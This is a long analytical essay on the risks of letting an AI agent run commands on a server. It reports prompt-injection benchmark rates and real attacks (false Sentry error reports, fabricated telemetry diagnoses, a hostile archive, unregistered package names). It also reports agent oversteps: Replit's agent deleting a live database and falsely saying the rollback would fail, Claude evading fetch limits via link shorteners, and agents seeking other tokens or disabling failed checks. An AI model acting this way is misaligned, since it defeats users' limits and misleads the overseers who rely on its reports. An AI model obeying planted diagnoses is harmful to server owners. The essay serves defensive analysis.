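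Anthropic's models had been improving on Gray Swan's tests throughout the summer. Claude Mythos 5 had the best score on record when Anthropic released it in June. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gain in agent safety was in injection resistance. According to The Decoder, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Their *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the outside benchmark.

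The kind of input an agent reads can matter as much as which model it runs on. VentureBeat compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts at an attack failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. One likely reason is that a coding agent gets file contents and command output as separate, labelled pieces of text, while an agent looking at a screen gets the user's own windows and a stranger's web page in a single picture.

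An agent that manages a server from the command line is closer to the coding case, which is an advantage, though a smaller one if the agent also browses the web for answers. Browser agents have improved too. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios when the model was tested inside Anthropic's own software. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an agent on a server.

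The other large difference between tests is whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. Fixed attacks, like the 1,810 in OpenAI's Gray Swan test, were written beforehand, often against other models. An adaptive attacker changes the text after seeing how the model responds, which is closer to what a determined person would do. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, cites success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeed, 200 attempts would still produce about 0.8 successes on average.

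The difficulty of an adaptive test depends on the attacker, and companies now train models to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model that finds attacks on OpenAI's other models so that the company can train them to resist. OpenAI then used the same system both to train Astra and to produce the 99.79% figure. A model trained against one attacker will probably resist that attacker better than it resists an unfamiliar one, so the outside result of 8.5% within 15 attempts is more useful for deciding whether to give Astra access to a server.

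OpenAI also tested planted text from other agents. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI revised the scenario repeatedly to make misbehaviour more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both almost always found the board. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. Where several people run agents on one server, planted instructions can also come from other agents, since a misled agent can leave notes that another agent reads.

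The table groups the main figures by test. Each row allows a fair comparison within itself, but not with the other rows.

| Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,810 fixed attacks on coding, tool use and computer use (OpenAI) | Within 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%; GPT-6 Astra 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, general injection test (The Decoder) | Within 15 | Opus 4.8 5.5%; Opus 5 2.0% |
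| OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect attacks (OpenAI) | Average per query | Before Astra 3.77%; GPT-6 Astra 0.21% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks (Digital Applied) | 200 per scenario | Opus 4.8 2.09%; Fable 5 0.41% |
| Constrained coding environment (VentureBeat) | 200 | Opus 4.6 0% |
| Graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 1, then 200 | Opus 4.6 17.8%, then 78.6% |

The rows do not form a single history. In order of release, the two coding rows give 0% for Opus 4.6, 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5. Read as one series, these figures would mean that Anthropic's models became easier to attack in the spring of 2026 and then partly recovered. More likely, the two tests used different scenarios or attackers of different strength.

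OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models scored too close to perfect for the results to be informative, and Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 5's resistance to injection partly on a new benchmark. When a company replaces an easy test with a harder one, the published rate of successful attacks can rise even if the model has become safer.

The units also differ, and converting one into another doesn't work. If OpenAI's rates per query, 3.77% and 0.21%, applied to each of 15 independent attempts, attacks would succeed against the older model in about 44% of scenarios and against Astra in about 3%. Gray Swan's figures were 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If Sol is the older model in OpenAI's comparison, the conversion overestimates its rate and underestimates Astra's.

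### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, can be used to check this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%.

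| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is reasonably accurate for ten attempts but inaccurate for 100, because 4.7% is an average over scenarios of varying difficulty. Early attempts tend to succeed in scenarios where the model is easy to mislead, while further attempts mostly fail in those where it resists. Whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios, the average chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is lower than the formula predicts from the average chance per attempt.

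The figures closely fit a simple model in which 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, each attempt in those scenarios has a 7.5% chance of success, and attacks in the other 37% never succeed. In this model, a single attempt succeeds on average 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%, of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeds in 34.1% of all scenarios, and at least one of 100 in 63%. Three measurements can't prove that the scenarios divide this way, and many other mixtures would fit about as well. Attackers may also have repeated themselves, so that once ten attempts had failed, the next ninety were likely to fail for the same reason.

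On either explanation, successes and failures each tend to cluster. In the two-group model, a server in the vulnerable group would fall within 100 attempts more than 99.9% of the time, and a server in the other group never would, so 63% is not every server's chance of falling to a persistent attacker. The owner usually doesn't know which group her server is in. Seeing ten attempts fail gives her some reason for optimism, but not much, because 46% of vulnerable servers would also survive ten under the two-group model.

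The graphical-interface results for Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, yet about a fifth of the attacks had still not succeeded after 200 attempts. Neither set of results shows what would happen after 1,000 attempts, so the scenarios with no successful attack might be secure or might just take more attempts to break.

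Attempts take an attacker little effort, but they can expose the attack. David C expects that most attackers will have to refine an attack before it works, and advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. A run of strange, failed tool calls could then reveal an attack early. This works best when the attacker has to practise on the server itself. An attacker who can rent the same model and practise elsewhere may need only one attempt on the real target, which makes the success rate for a single attempt misleading in the other direction.

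### Planted instructions outside the laboratory

Security researchers have found many ways to hijack real products, though a flaw they report to the developer may never harm anyone. Liu and colleagues cite one in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135. A planted instruction could lead the agent to edit the file that lists its connections to outside tools, which could run an attacker's code without the user's approval. An agent can therefore do damage without running an obviously dangerous command, simply by editing a text file that another part of the harness acts on.

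In July 2025 an attacker added an instruction to the public code of the Amazon Q coding assistant to wipe users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon included it in an official release. Amazon said that an error in the added code prevented it from running and that no customer lost anything. The attack used the software supply chain, as the xz backdoor did, but its payload was an instruction in plain English.

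An incident in February 2026 that also began with a public issue tracker did affect users. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used another agent, built on Claude, to sort incoming bug reports. On 9 February, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could mislead the sorting agent through the title of a bug report, then go on to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen publishing credential, apparently obtained by the route Khan had described, to release a version that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. People downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it some eight hours later. The only confirmed harm was the unwanted installation of OpenClaw, a legitimate program, but the same release could have installed something much more harmful.

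It is hard to estimate how often attackers plant instructions from a handful of incidents, because most failures leave no trace and a victim may never learn why an agent acted as it did. The measured success rates don't provide that estimate either, because they measure only how often an attack works when someone attempts it.

With the illustrative figures for the example server, the agent becomes the riskier arrangement once the yearly chance of a successful injection passes 1.8%. That chance depends on how likely an attacker is to target the server and how likely the attacker is to succeed. If an attacker makes 15 attempts and the benchmark rates carry over to this server, the chance of success against Opus 5 is 2.0%, so the agent is the worse choice only if the yearly chance of such an attack exceeds 90%. The threshold is about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, with a success rate of 8.5%, and about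 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a rate of 27.0%. For a small company's internal server, even 7% may be more than the real chance of an attack. A popular open-source project with a public tracker and thousands of downstream users, as Cline was, should probably assume that somebody will try.

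## Misleading the model without giving it an instruction

Even a model that never obeys instructions in a stranger's text could run a harmful command if someone misled it about the facts. Suppose the key holder asks her agent to find out why the website on the example server keeps failing. An attacker has arranged for the logs to make a recent update to the database software look like the cause, so the agent reinstalls the previous version, which has a known security hole. The agent is still working for the key holder, and reinstalling that version would have been sensible if the logs had been accurate.

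That condition separates this attack from prompt injection. Going back to the old version would have been a good repair if the update had caused the failures. Sending the server's keys to an unknown address would not have helped the key holder whatever the facts were, so a model that sends them because of a request in a bug report has obeyed a planted instruction. This attack also differs from the badly quoted file name, which is a flaw in the shell, because no program has misread its input. Many real attacks fall between injection and deception, because the planted text contains both a false claim and a recommended remedy.

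### Two projects with identical setup notes

Two software projects could have identical setup notes that tell the reader to install a helper package, use it to fetch some data, and then run the tests. The helper fetches the data in both projects, but in the hostile one it also copies every password it can find. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, described a case much like the hostile project after Anthropic published a test in which all 720 injection attempts against Claude Code failed. He was not sure how any version of Claude Code's automatic review could stop it.

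Separating instructions from data would not solve this problem, because the model's job includes following setup notes. Even a model that treated the notes purely as data would conclude from them that the project needs the helper.

The difficulty can be put exactly. Let o be everything the model has read. If o is the same for both projects, then

P(run the helper | o, honest) = P(run the helper | o, hostile)

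A model that sets up 95% of honest projects from such notes will therefore also run the helper in 95% of hostile ones, and training can't separate the two figures while the notes, o, stay the same. The notes don't help the model estimate the danger either. By Bayes' rule, reading them multiplies the odds that a project is hostile by P(o | hostile) / P(o | honest), and an attacker who copies the notes of honest projects keeps that ratio close to 1.

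Running the helper can still be the right policy. If a hostile helper does 1,000 times as much harm as a working project does good, running helpers does more good than harm on average as long as fewer than about one project in 1,000 is hostile. But attackers choose where to put hostile projects, so an average over all projects may be a poor guide for a company they have targeted.

To do better, the model needs an observation that differs between the projects, such as the helper's code, its age, its publisher, or what it does on an isolated machine. A human contractor with the same notes needs one too, but can phone the colleague who recommended the project, may remember that somebody else was running it last year, and can leave the job until tomorrow. An agent has only the channels its harness provides, and many of them lead to pages that the attacker can edit. But an agent can read the source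 code of the helper and all its dependencies in a few minutes, which few contractors would do for a routine installation.

Reading every file in a project doesn't always reveal an attack. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN security programme built a project containing no malicious code or instructions. Claude Code followed the setup notes, met an error during installation and applied the remedy in the error message, which gave the attacker a shell on the machine. According to TechRadar, every visible file passed ordinary review because the dangerous part arrived only at run time, in a DNS record. A contractor who read every file would also have found nothing and might well have applied the same remedy.

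A study from August 2026 came close to running the thought experiment on real companies, and all the notes were honest. Many websites now publish documentation files for AI agents to read. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies. On 120 sites, the files pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put up packages that only contacted the researchers' server.

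*AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (The News International, 2026) reports that a machine at a Fortune 500 company installed one of the newly registered packages within an hour, and that dozens of other organisations followed. Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were all vulnerable in the researchers' own tests. The unregistered names probably had innocent origins, such as abandoned packages, renamed projects and copying mistakes. An outdated line in the documentation became dangerous once a stranger owned the name it mentioned. No one had planted or altered any text, so an injection filter would have found nothing hostile. But the packages were brand new, and an agent could have noticed this by checking their age before installing them.

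### False error reports

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described an attack that the company calls agentjacking. The attack used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps for developers. A website's errors happen in visitors' browsers, so its public code contains the key for sending reports, and anyone can use that key to send a false one. Tenet's false reports included a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent followed the advice and ran Tenet's code with the developer's privileges.

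Tenet reported that more than 100 agents acted on its false reports. The success rate was 85% across the most popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026). Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would let an attacker submit a false report, but an organisation is in danger only if somebody there also connects an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

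Muncaster compares the attack to indirect prompt injection, and the false reports did contain something to run. But the agents appear to have run it because they mistook it for the error tracker's advice on the problem they had been asked to solve. This may be why telling them to ignore untrusted data did not help, since that warning works only if the model recognises the data as untrusted.

Tenet's claim that a developer could verify whether an error came from a real crash, and an agent could not, seems too strong. The error report gives a developer no proof of its origin either. Both could check whether the program contains the code that supposedly failed, and an agent with the source files open could do it faster. Tenet's result shows that the agents usually didn't check.

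According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but decided against a fundamental fix, saying it was "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one piece of text, but an attacker can avoid the filter by rewording. Sentry has a point about the root cause, since a service that takes reports from strangers' browsers can't verify which crashes happened. It could still mark more clearly which parts of a report came from outside, so that a stranger's text no longer looks like Sentry's.

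### False signs of trouble on a server

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested an attack similar to the database example on agents that diagnose and repair server faults. These agents work from telemetry, the logs, measurements and request records a system keeps about itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls telemetry "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". When a request fails, for instance, a server often records part of what the visitor sent.

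Deceiving an automated defender this way predates language-model agents. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who acts on a network to bias what a learning defender observes, without touching the defender's data directly. That attacker already controlled some of the machines, whereas Pasquini and colleagues' attacker is an outsider who can only use the public website and knows nothing about the agent behind it. The outsider causes errors whose log entries contain a plausible but false explanation and a matching repair, and these errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

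The researchers tried this on three realistic test applications, with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs: adding an untrusted software source, going back to a vulnerable version, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 runs. Another model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. A run counted as a success if the agent chose the attacker's repair, although in some deployments a person would still have to carry it out.

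However, a person might not catch the false diagnosis, because the agents often made it more convincing by adding true details from their own investigation, such as the exact version of the web server.

For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues put ten well-known injection phrases into the same logs, in the setting that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in just over half the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. This shows that a model can be good at spotting orders in a log and still accept a bad explanation from the same log. It doesn't show that a false diagnosis works better than the best injection, because these were crude phrases from public collections. Two commercial-grade injection detectors, from Microsoft and Meta, missed every false diagnosis, and a third detector caught 15%.

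The models tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are old as of late 2026. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1. Current models probably do better still, so neither figure should be applied to a current agent.

The researchers also found a defence that needs no judgement from the model. Before the agent reads the telemetry, ordinary software replaces everything a visitor supplied with a neutral label, so that a false explanation in the user-name field becomes something like "User 12". Every attack failed against this defence. On 12 repair tasks, each run three times without an attacker, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it. The defence works much as a parameterised query does, as long as the software knows every field that a visitor can fill. The agent loses little, because it rarely needs a visitor's exact words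 to repair a server. The same defence wouldn't work for setup notes, because the agent needs their exact words.

### A hostile folder

In late August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran ordinary-looking code that also loaded a malicious file from the archive. Three days after writing about the attack, Willison accepted and added a reader's correction that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. He called it a "confused environment attack". A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* likewise thought it was less an injection than a trojan tailored to Claude's usual behavior, meaning a harmful program disguised as a harmless one.

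In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley writes that Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80% on small samples, with three successes in five runs for the main version of the attack. Three out of five is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 95%. Even 15% is far above the result of an injection test that included the same model in the same mode, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. A good score on injection tests evidently doesn't show that a model resists attacks of this kind.

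This changes the estimate for the example server. At a success rate of 2.0%, the agent was the worse choice only if the yearly chance of an attack exceeded 90%. At a success rate of 60%, that threshold falls to 3%. The 60% is a rough figure for one attack that its inventor had prepared carefully, and the agent would have to come across something similar. But the 3% threshold is more prudent for a server that a skilled attacker has reason to target.

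According to Crosley, the response to Rehberger's report was to recommend isolating the agent through the operating system and controlling its outgoing network traffic. Neither measure depends on the model recognising the trick. In some runs the model did recognise it, but too late to prevent the hostile file from running.

Another commenter on the forum objected that the attack doesn't need Claude, because a person given a similar archive might also run code in the same folder and fall for it. The objection is fair, so direct access to the shell doesn't remove this risk. But an attacker could build the attack around the tools Claude usually uses, and a person who works differently might never trigger it.

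### Rehearsing against the same model

Unlimited practice on his own copy of the SSH server software won't help an attacker pass the login check, because the server accepts a key login only with proof that the user holds the right private key. It applies that rule identically to every request, however plausible, and the attacker's practice server has different keys. Practice helps only if he is looking for a flaw in the software, such as the OpenSSH timing error that Qualys found. Once the developers fix such a flaw, the attack stops working on every server that installs the fix.

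A model deciding whether to run a command has no equivalent of the private key. It judges whether the command makes sense in context, and an attacker can subscribe to the same model. He can test different versions of a misleading log entry or project on his own copy of the agent and use only the one that works best. An average success rate over many attack texts therefore understates the success rate a prepared attacker can expect.

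Practising on the target is much easier to notice. Willison describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of one man's OpenClaw agent by sending it email. Every attempt failed, and the volume of mail led Google to suspend the account.

Rehearsal may be useful even to an attacker who doesn't know which model the target uses. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and *5 AI Coding Tools Invented the Same 127 Fake Packages* (2026) reports that researchers found 127 invented names common to all five models they tested. As of April, 53 of those names were still available to register. This finding covers only one kind of error, and a false diagnosis that misleads one model may not mislead the others.

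The attacker also can't fully copy the target's agent, which has its own instruction files, saved notes and permission rules. Because the agent's output is sampled, an attack that worked in rehearsal can fail against the real target. This uncertainty helps the defender, but Pasquini and colleagues' attacks usually succeeded without any knowledge of the target's internals.

Another reply is that a model can investigate before it acts. It can look up a package's age, compare an error report with the code, or run a suspicious program in isolation. Suppose one project in 1,000 is hostile, and a check clears every honest project but only one hostile project in ten. A project that passes then has about a one in 10,000 chance of being hostile. This gain depends on the attacker not having prepared for the check. If he knows from rehearsal that the agent reads the source code, he can keep the harmful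 part out of it, as the 0DIN researchers did. Checks are most reliable when they use information he can't easily change, such as the date a package registry first recorded a name.

Model updates also work against him, because a trick that worked on the old version may fail on the new one, and he gets no warning. Companies respond to published attacks too. Anthropic used the findings from internal and outside testing to strengthen auto mode before making it the default. Willison records that the company fixed a flaw that could let Claude's web-browsing tool leak a user's personal details. The fix restricted which links the tool could open, rather than relying on better judgement by the model.

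Updating the model protects best against traps that an attacker set long ago, such as a misleading page that an agent reads months later. It protects less against an attacker who can rent the new version and test the attack again the day before. An update may also change the agent's behaviour without warning to the key holder, so an agent that used to check the age of packages on her server might stop doing so.

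## Ambiguous requests and commands nobody meant

An agent can delete the wrong files on the example server even if no attacker has misled it. The key holder may name the wrong files when she types a command herself, but the shell runs the command as written. If she makes a request instead, the model has to infer which files she means and what to do with them.

### "Delete the old logs"

Suppose she types "delete the old logs". The request leaves at least five details open.

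| Detail | Some reasonable readings |
|---|---|
| Host | The server she is logged in to; its standby copy; every server in the group |
| Directory | The logs of the operating system, the web server, the company's own application or the database |
| Age | Over 30 days; over 90 days; from before this year; every log the system has finished writing |
| Linked files | Delete only a link that points to a log on another disk; delete that log as well |
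| Backups | Keep the backup copies; delete them too |

Taking one reading from each row gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 192 combinations, and each calls for different commands. The context rules out many of them. If she has spent the morning asking about the web server, she probably means its logs. But even if the model settles each detail correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time, so it misreads about one request in ten.

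Some misreadings do little harm. If a user asks for old files to be deleted, meaning those older than 30 days, and the model assumes 90, a few files stay on the disk for longer. Other misreadings can permanently destroy data. The database PostgreSQL used to store its crash-recovery records in a directory called pg_xlog. Its developers renamed the directory in 2017 because users had mistaken the records for disposable logs and deleted them, permanently losing data.

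As those users showed, typing the command by hand doesn't guarantee a good choice. But the key holder has to choose a directory to type the command, whereas she can make the request without noticing that she hasn't specified one. She may also remember that the auditors want last year's logs.

### Intent, reach and authority

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

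1. **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve.
2. **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test one.
3. **Prompt injection.** Planted instructions turn the agent to an attacker's purpose.
4. **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

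When Anthropic wrote this list, it said it did not see the fourth cause in practice. The boundary between the first and fourth causes has since become less clear, because the alignment assessments in the company's system cards include reckless and destructive actions even when the model was pursuing the user's goal.

In two examples from Anthropic's internal incident log, a helpful agent went wrong in different ways. In the first, a user asked it to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a software project, some kept on a programmer's own machine and others shared through a server. The agent listed the shared branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. In the second, a user of a computing cluster said "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

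If the first user meant only the branches on their own machine, the agent misread the user's intent. The second agent understood that the user wanted to cancel a job, but if the job belonged to a colleague, the agent misjudged what its command would affect. Either agent could also have exceeded the user's authority, because a user who wants a colleague's branch deleted or job cancelled may not have the right to order it.

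Other entries in the log involve no misunderstanding. One agent got a login error and started searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check and tried again with the check switched off.

Anthropic doesn't quite draw these distinctions. It attributes the branch deletion to a misinterpreted instruction but also classes it as overeager. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. An agent has to ask which branches the user meant, because only the user knows. It can look up who owns a job in the cluster's records without bothering anyone. Neither asking nor looking things up helps with an agent that knows a safety check has failed and skips it.

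### Documented losses

In July 2025 Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the online community SaaStr. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Lemkin said the deletion also came during a code freeze, when nobody is allowed to change the software.

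The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. It did work, and he got his data back, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore. Users who depend on an agent to run commands may also depend on it to explain what can be undone, so a wrong explanation can make a recoverable loss permanent.

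Lemkin's instruction was clear, so a clarifying question would not have saved the database. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. The separation works even if the agent ignores the user's instructions.

A 2026 case appears to have been worse. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at PocketOS, a company that provides systems to car-rental businesses. The agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It deleted the company's live database and the volume-level backups, one obvious means of restoring it, which disrupted the rental businesses. Ji and colleagues blame the instruction because nothing in it enforced the limit to staging. But Lemkin's agent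 broke an explicit limit, so better wording might not have protected PocketOS either.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. The company sorted them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
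- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, which mentioned "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields empty.

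Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and notified each agency involved. It also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The link-shortening cases most resemble ordinary server work. The tool rejected a request, and the model treated the rejection as an obstacle to its task instead of a limit on it. An administrator has reason to worry that an agent will react the same way to a "permission denied" message.

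### How often agents overstep

Anthropic's monitoring suggests that serious oversteps are rare in normal use. For Mythos 5.1, the unwanted actions Anthropic describes appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at an independent goal. In a separate test by an outside party, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

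One in 10,000 responses is less reassuring for a long task, which can take hundreds of responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response were independent, a task with 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one such action. The reported rate is below 0.01%, so 2% is an upper limit. The reported rate may also exclude honest mistakes, since a monitor looking for misconduct could easily take the deletion of the wrong log directory for ordinary work.

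Rates are much higher in tests that give the model a chance to do damage. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed one test of destructive actions 0.8% of the time, down from 25.0% for Opus 4.5. In another test, set in Claude Code, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 40% to 48% of the time. The researchers used prefills in that second test, writing the beginning of the model's response for it, so the rates don't describe what it would do on its own.

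Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go outside its limits.

None of these figures measures how much the outcome depends on the request. Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting a stale branch, restarting a test deployment or shortening the time a system keeps its debug logs. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how exactly it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was the same in every version, and ordinary software checked what the agent had changed.

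Vagueness about the target did the most harm:

| Result | Target fully named | Target described most vaguely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted (share of all runs) | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Did only the intended action (share of runs in which it acted) | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed a wrong target (same) | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Went beyond the necessary scope (same) | 31.4% | 87.0% |

When the agents didn't know which object the user meant, they usually picked a plausible one and went ahead. Depending on the model and harness, they overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

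The researchers made most of the requests vague on purpose, switched off permission prompts and used mainly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so these results are not estimates of how often agents cause incidents. A stronger model would probably guess better, but it would still have to guess when several files fit the description equally well.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AM-Bench*, with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote a complete request for each of 48 tasks, along with versions in which the goal, the background information or the limits on permitted actions were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as compliant only if the agent stayed within the limits in the complete request, even when the version it received didn't mention them.

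| Request | Agent finished the task | Agent stayed within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

A missing limit is more dangerous than a missing goal because the agent finishes the job and everything looks fine, whereas a missing goal tends to stop the work and the user notices. The 4.7% shows that agents can't be relied on to work out unstated limits for themselves. It isn't evidence of disobedience, because the agents hadn't been told the rules and the test deliberately offered them tools that broke those rules. The auditors' need for last year's logs is an unstated limit. Agents given a complete request stayed within the limits almost every time, so the key holder could have prevented most of the trouble by mentioning the auditors.

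### The same errors by hand

The GitLab engineer who accidentally cleared the live database in 2017 knew what he wanted to delete. He was working late at night to fix the copying of data to the standby server. He stopped the deletion after a second or two, but most of the data was already gone. GitLab then found that its regular backups had been failing unnoticed. It restored the database from a snapshot that the same engineer had taken about six hours earlier for another purpose.

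A month later, an Amazon engineer investigating a slow billing system tried to remove a few servers from part of S3, the company's storage service. According to Amazon's public account, the engineer was following an established procedure but entered one part of the command incorrectly, which removed far more servers than intended. Two central parts of the service had to restart, and websites that depended on S3 had trouble for about four hours. Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and stops at a safe minimum.

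GitLab's engineer was mistaken about which machine he was on, and Amazon's mistyped a command, so each command affected systems its author hadn't meant to touch. Neither engineer had misread a request or exceeded their authority. A model could prevent many errors like these. It rarely mistypes, it can check the machine's name before every deletion, and its training data probably included PostgreSQL's warnings about deleting the wrong directory. But models also run commands that affect systems nobody meant them to touch, as the agent at PocketOS did.

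A language model adds a risk of misread intent mainly when the person making the request could have typed the command herself, because nobody else would then have had to interpret it. Many administrators, however, act on other people's requests all day. An administrator whose manager writes "delete the old logs" has to settle the same five details as the model, and she can misread the request too. Giving the request to a model instead changes who interprets it, though the administrator is more likely to have heard about the audit.

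Exceeded authority is harder to classify. An administrator at a shell can exceed her authority only by breaking her employer's rules, but an agent working for her can also exceed its authority by going beyond what she wanted.

There is little evidence on which arrangement produces more harmful commands overall. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report results for human administrators on their tasks. The famous incidents can't be used to calculate rates of harm, because nobody knows how many commands people and agents ran without causing any. A useful study would give the same jobs, on copies of the same servers, to administrators with a shell and to administrators with an agent, and then compare the damage. The administrators would have to know the servers already, because the advantage of direct access depends on that knowledge.

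In the illustrative figures for the example server, the agent has a 6% yearly chance of making a harmful mistake, compared with 16% for the key holder on the same work, and the harm is 20 in either case. Because the agent also brings new attack paths, the two arrangements carry equal risk when its chance of a mistake reaches 10%. To lower the risk, it therefore has to make fewer than five harmful mistakes for every eight the key holder makes. If its mistakes also tended to destroy the backups, causing the maximum harm of 100, the threshold would fall to 2%.

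### When a question is worth its cost

The model can avoid some of these mistakes by asking first. Let p be the chance that it has misread the request, L the loss if it acts on the wrong reading, and c the cost of a question, mostly the user's time. Acting at once costs pL on average, while asking costs c, provided the answer settles the matter. So the model should ask when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c / L

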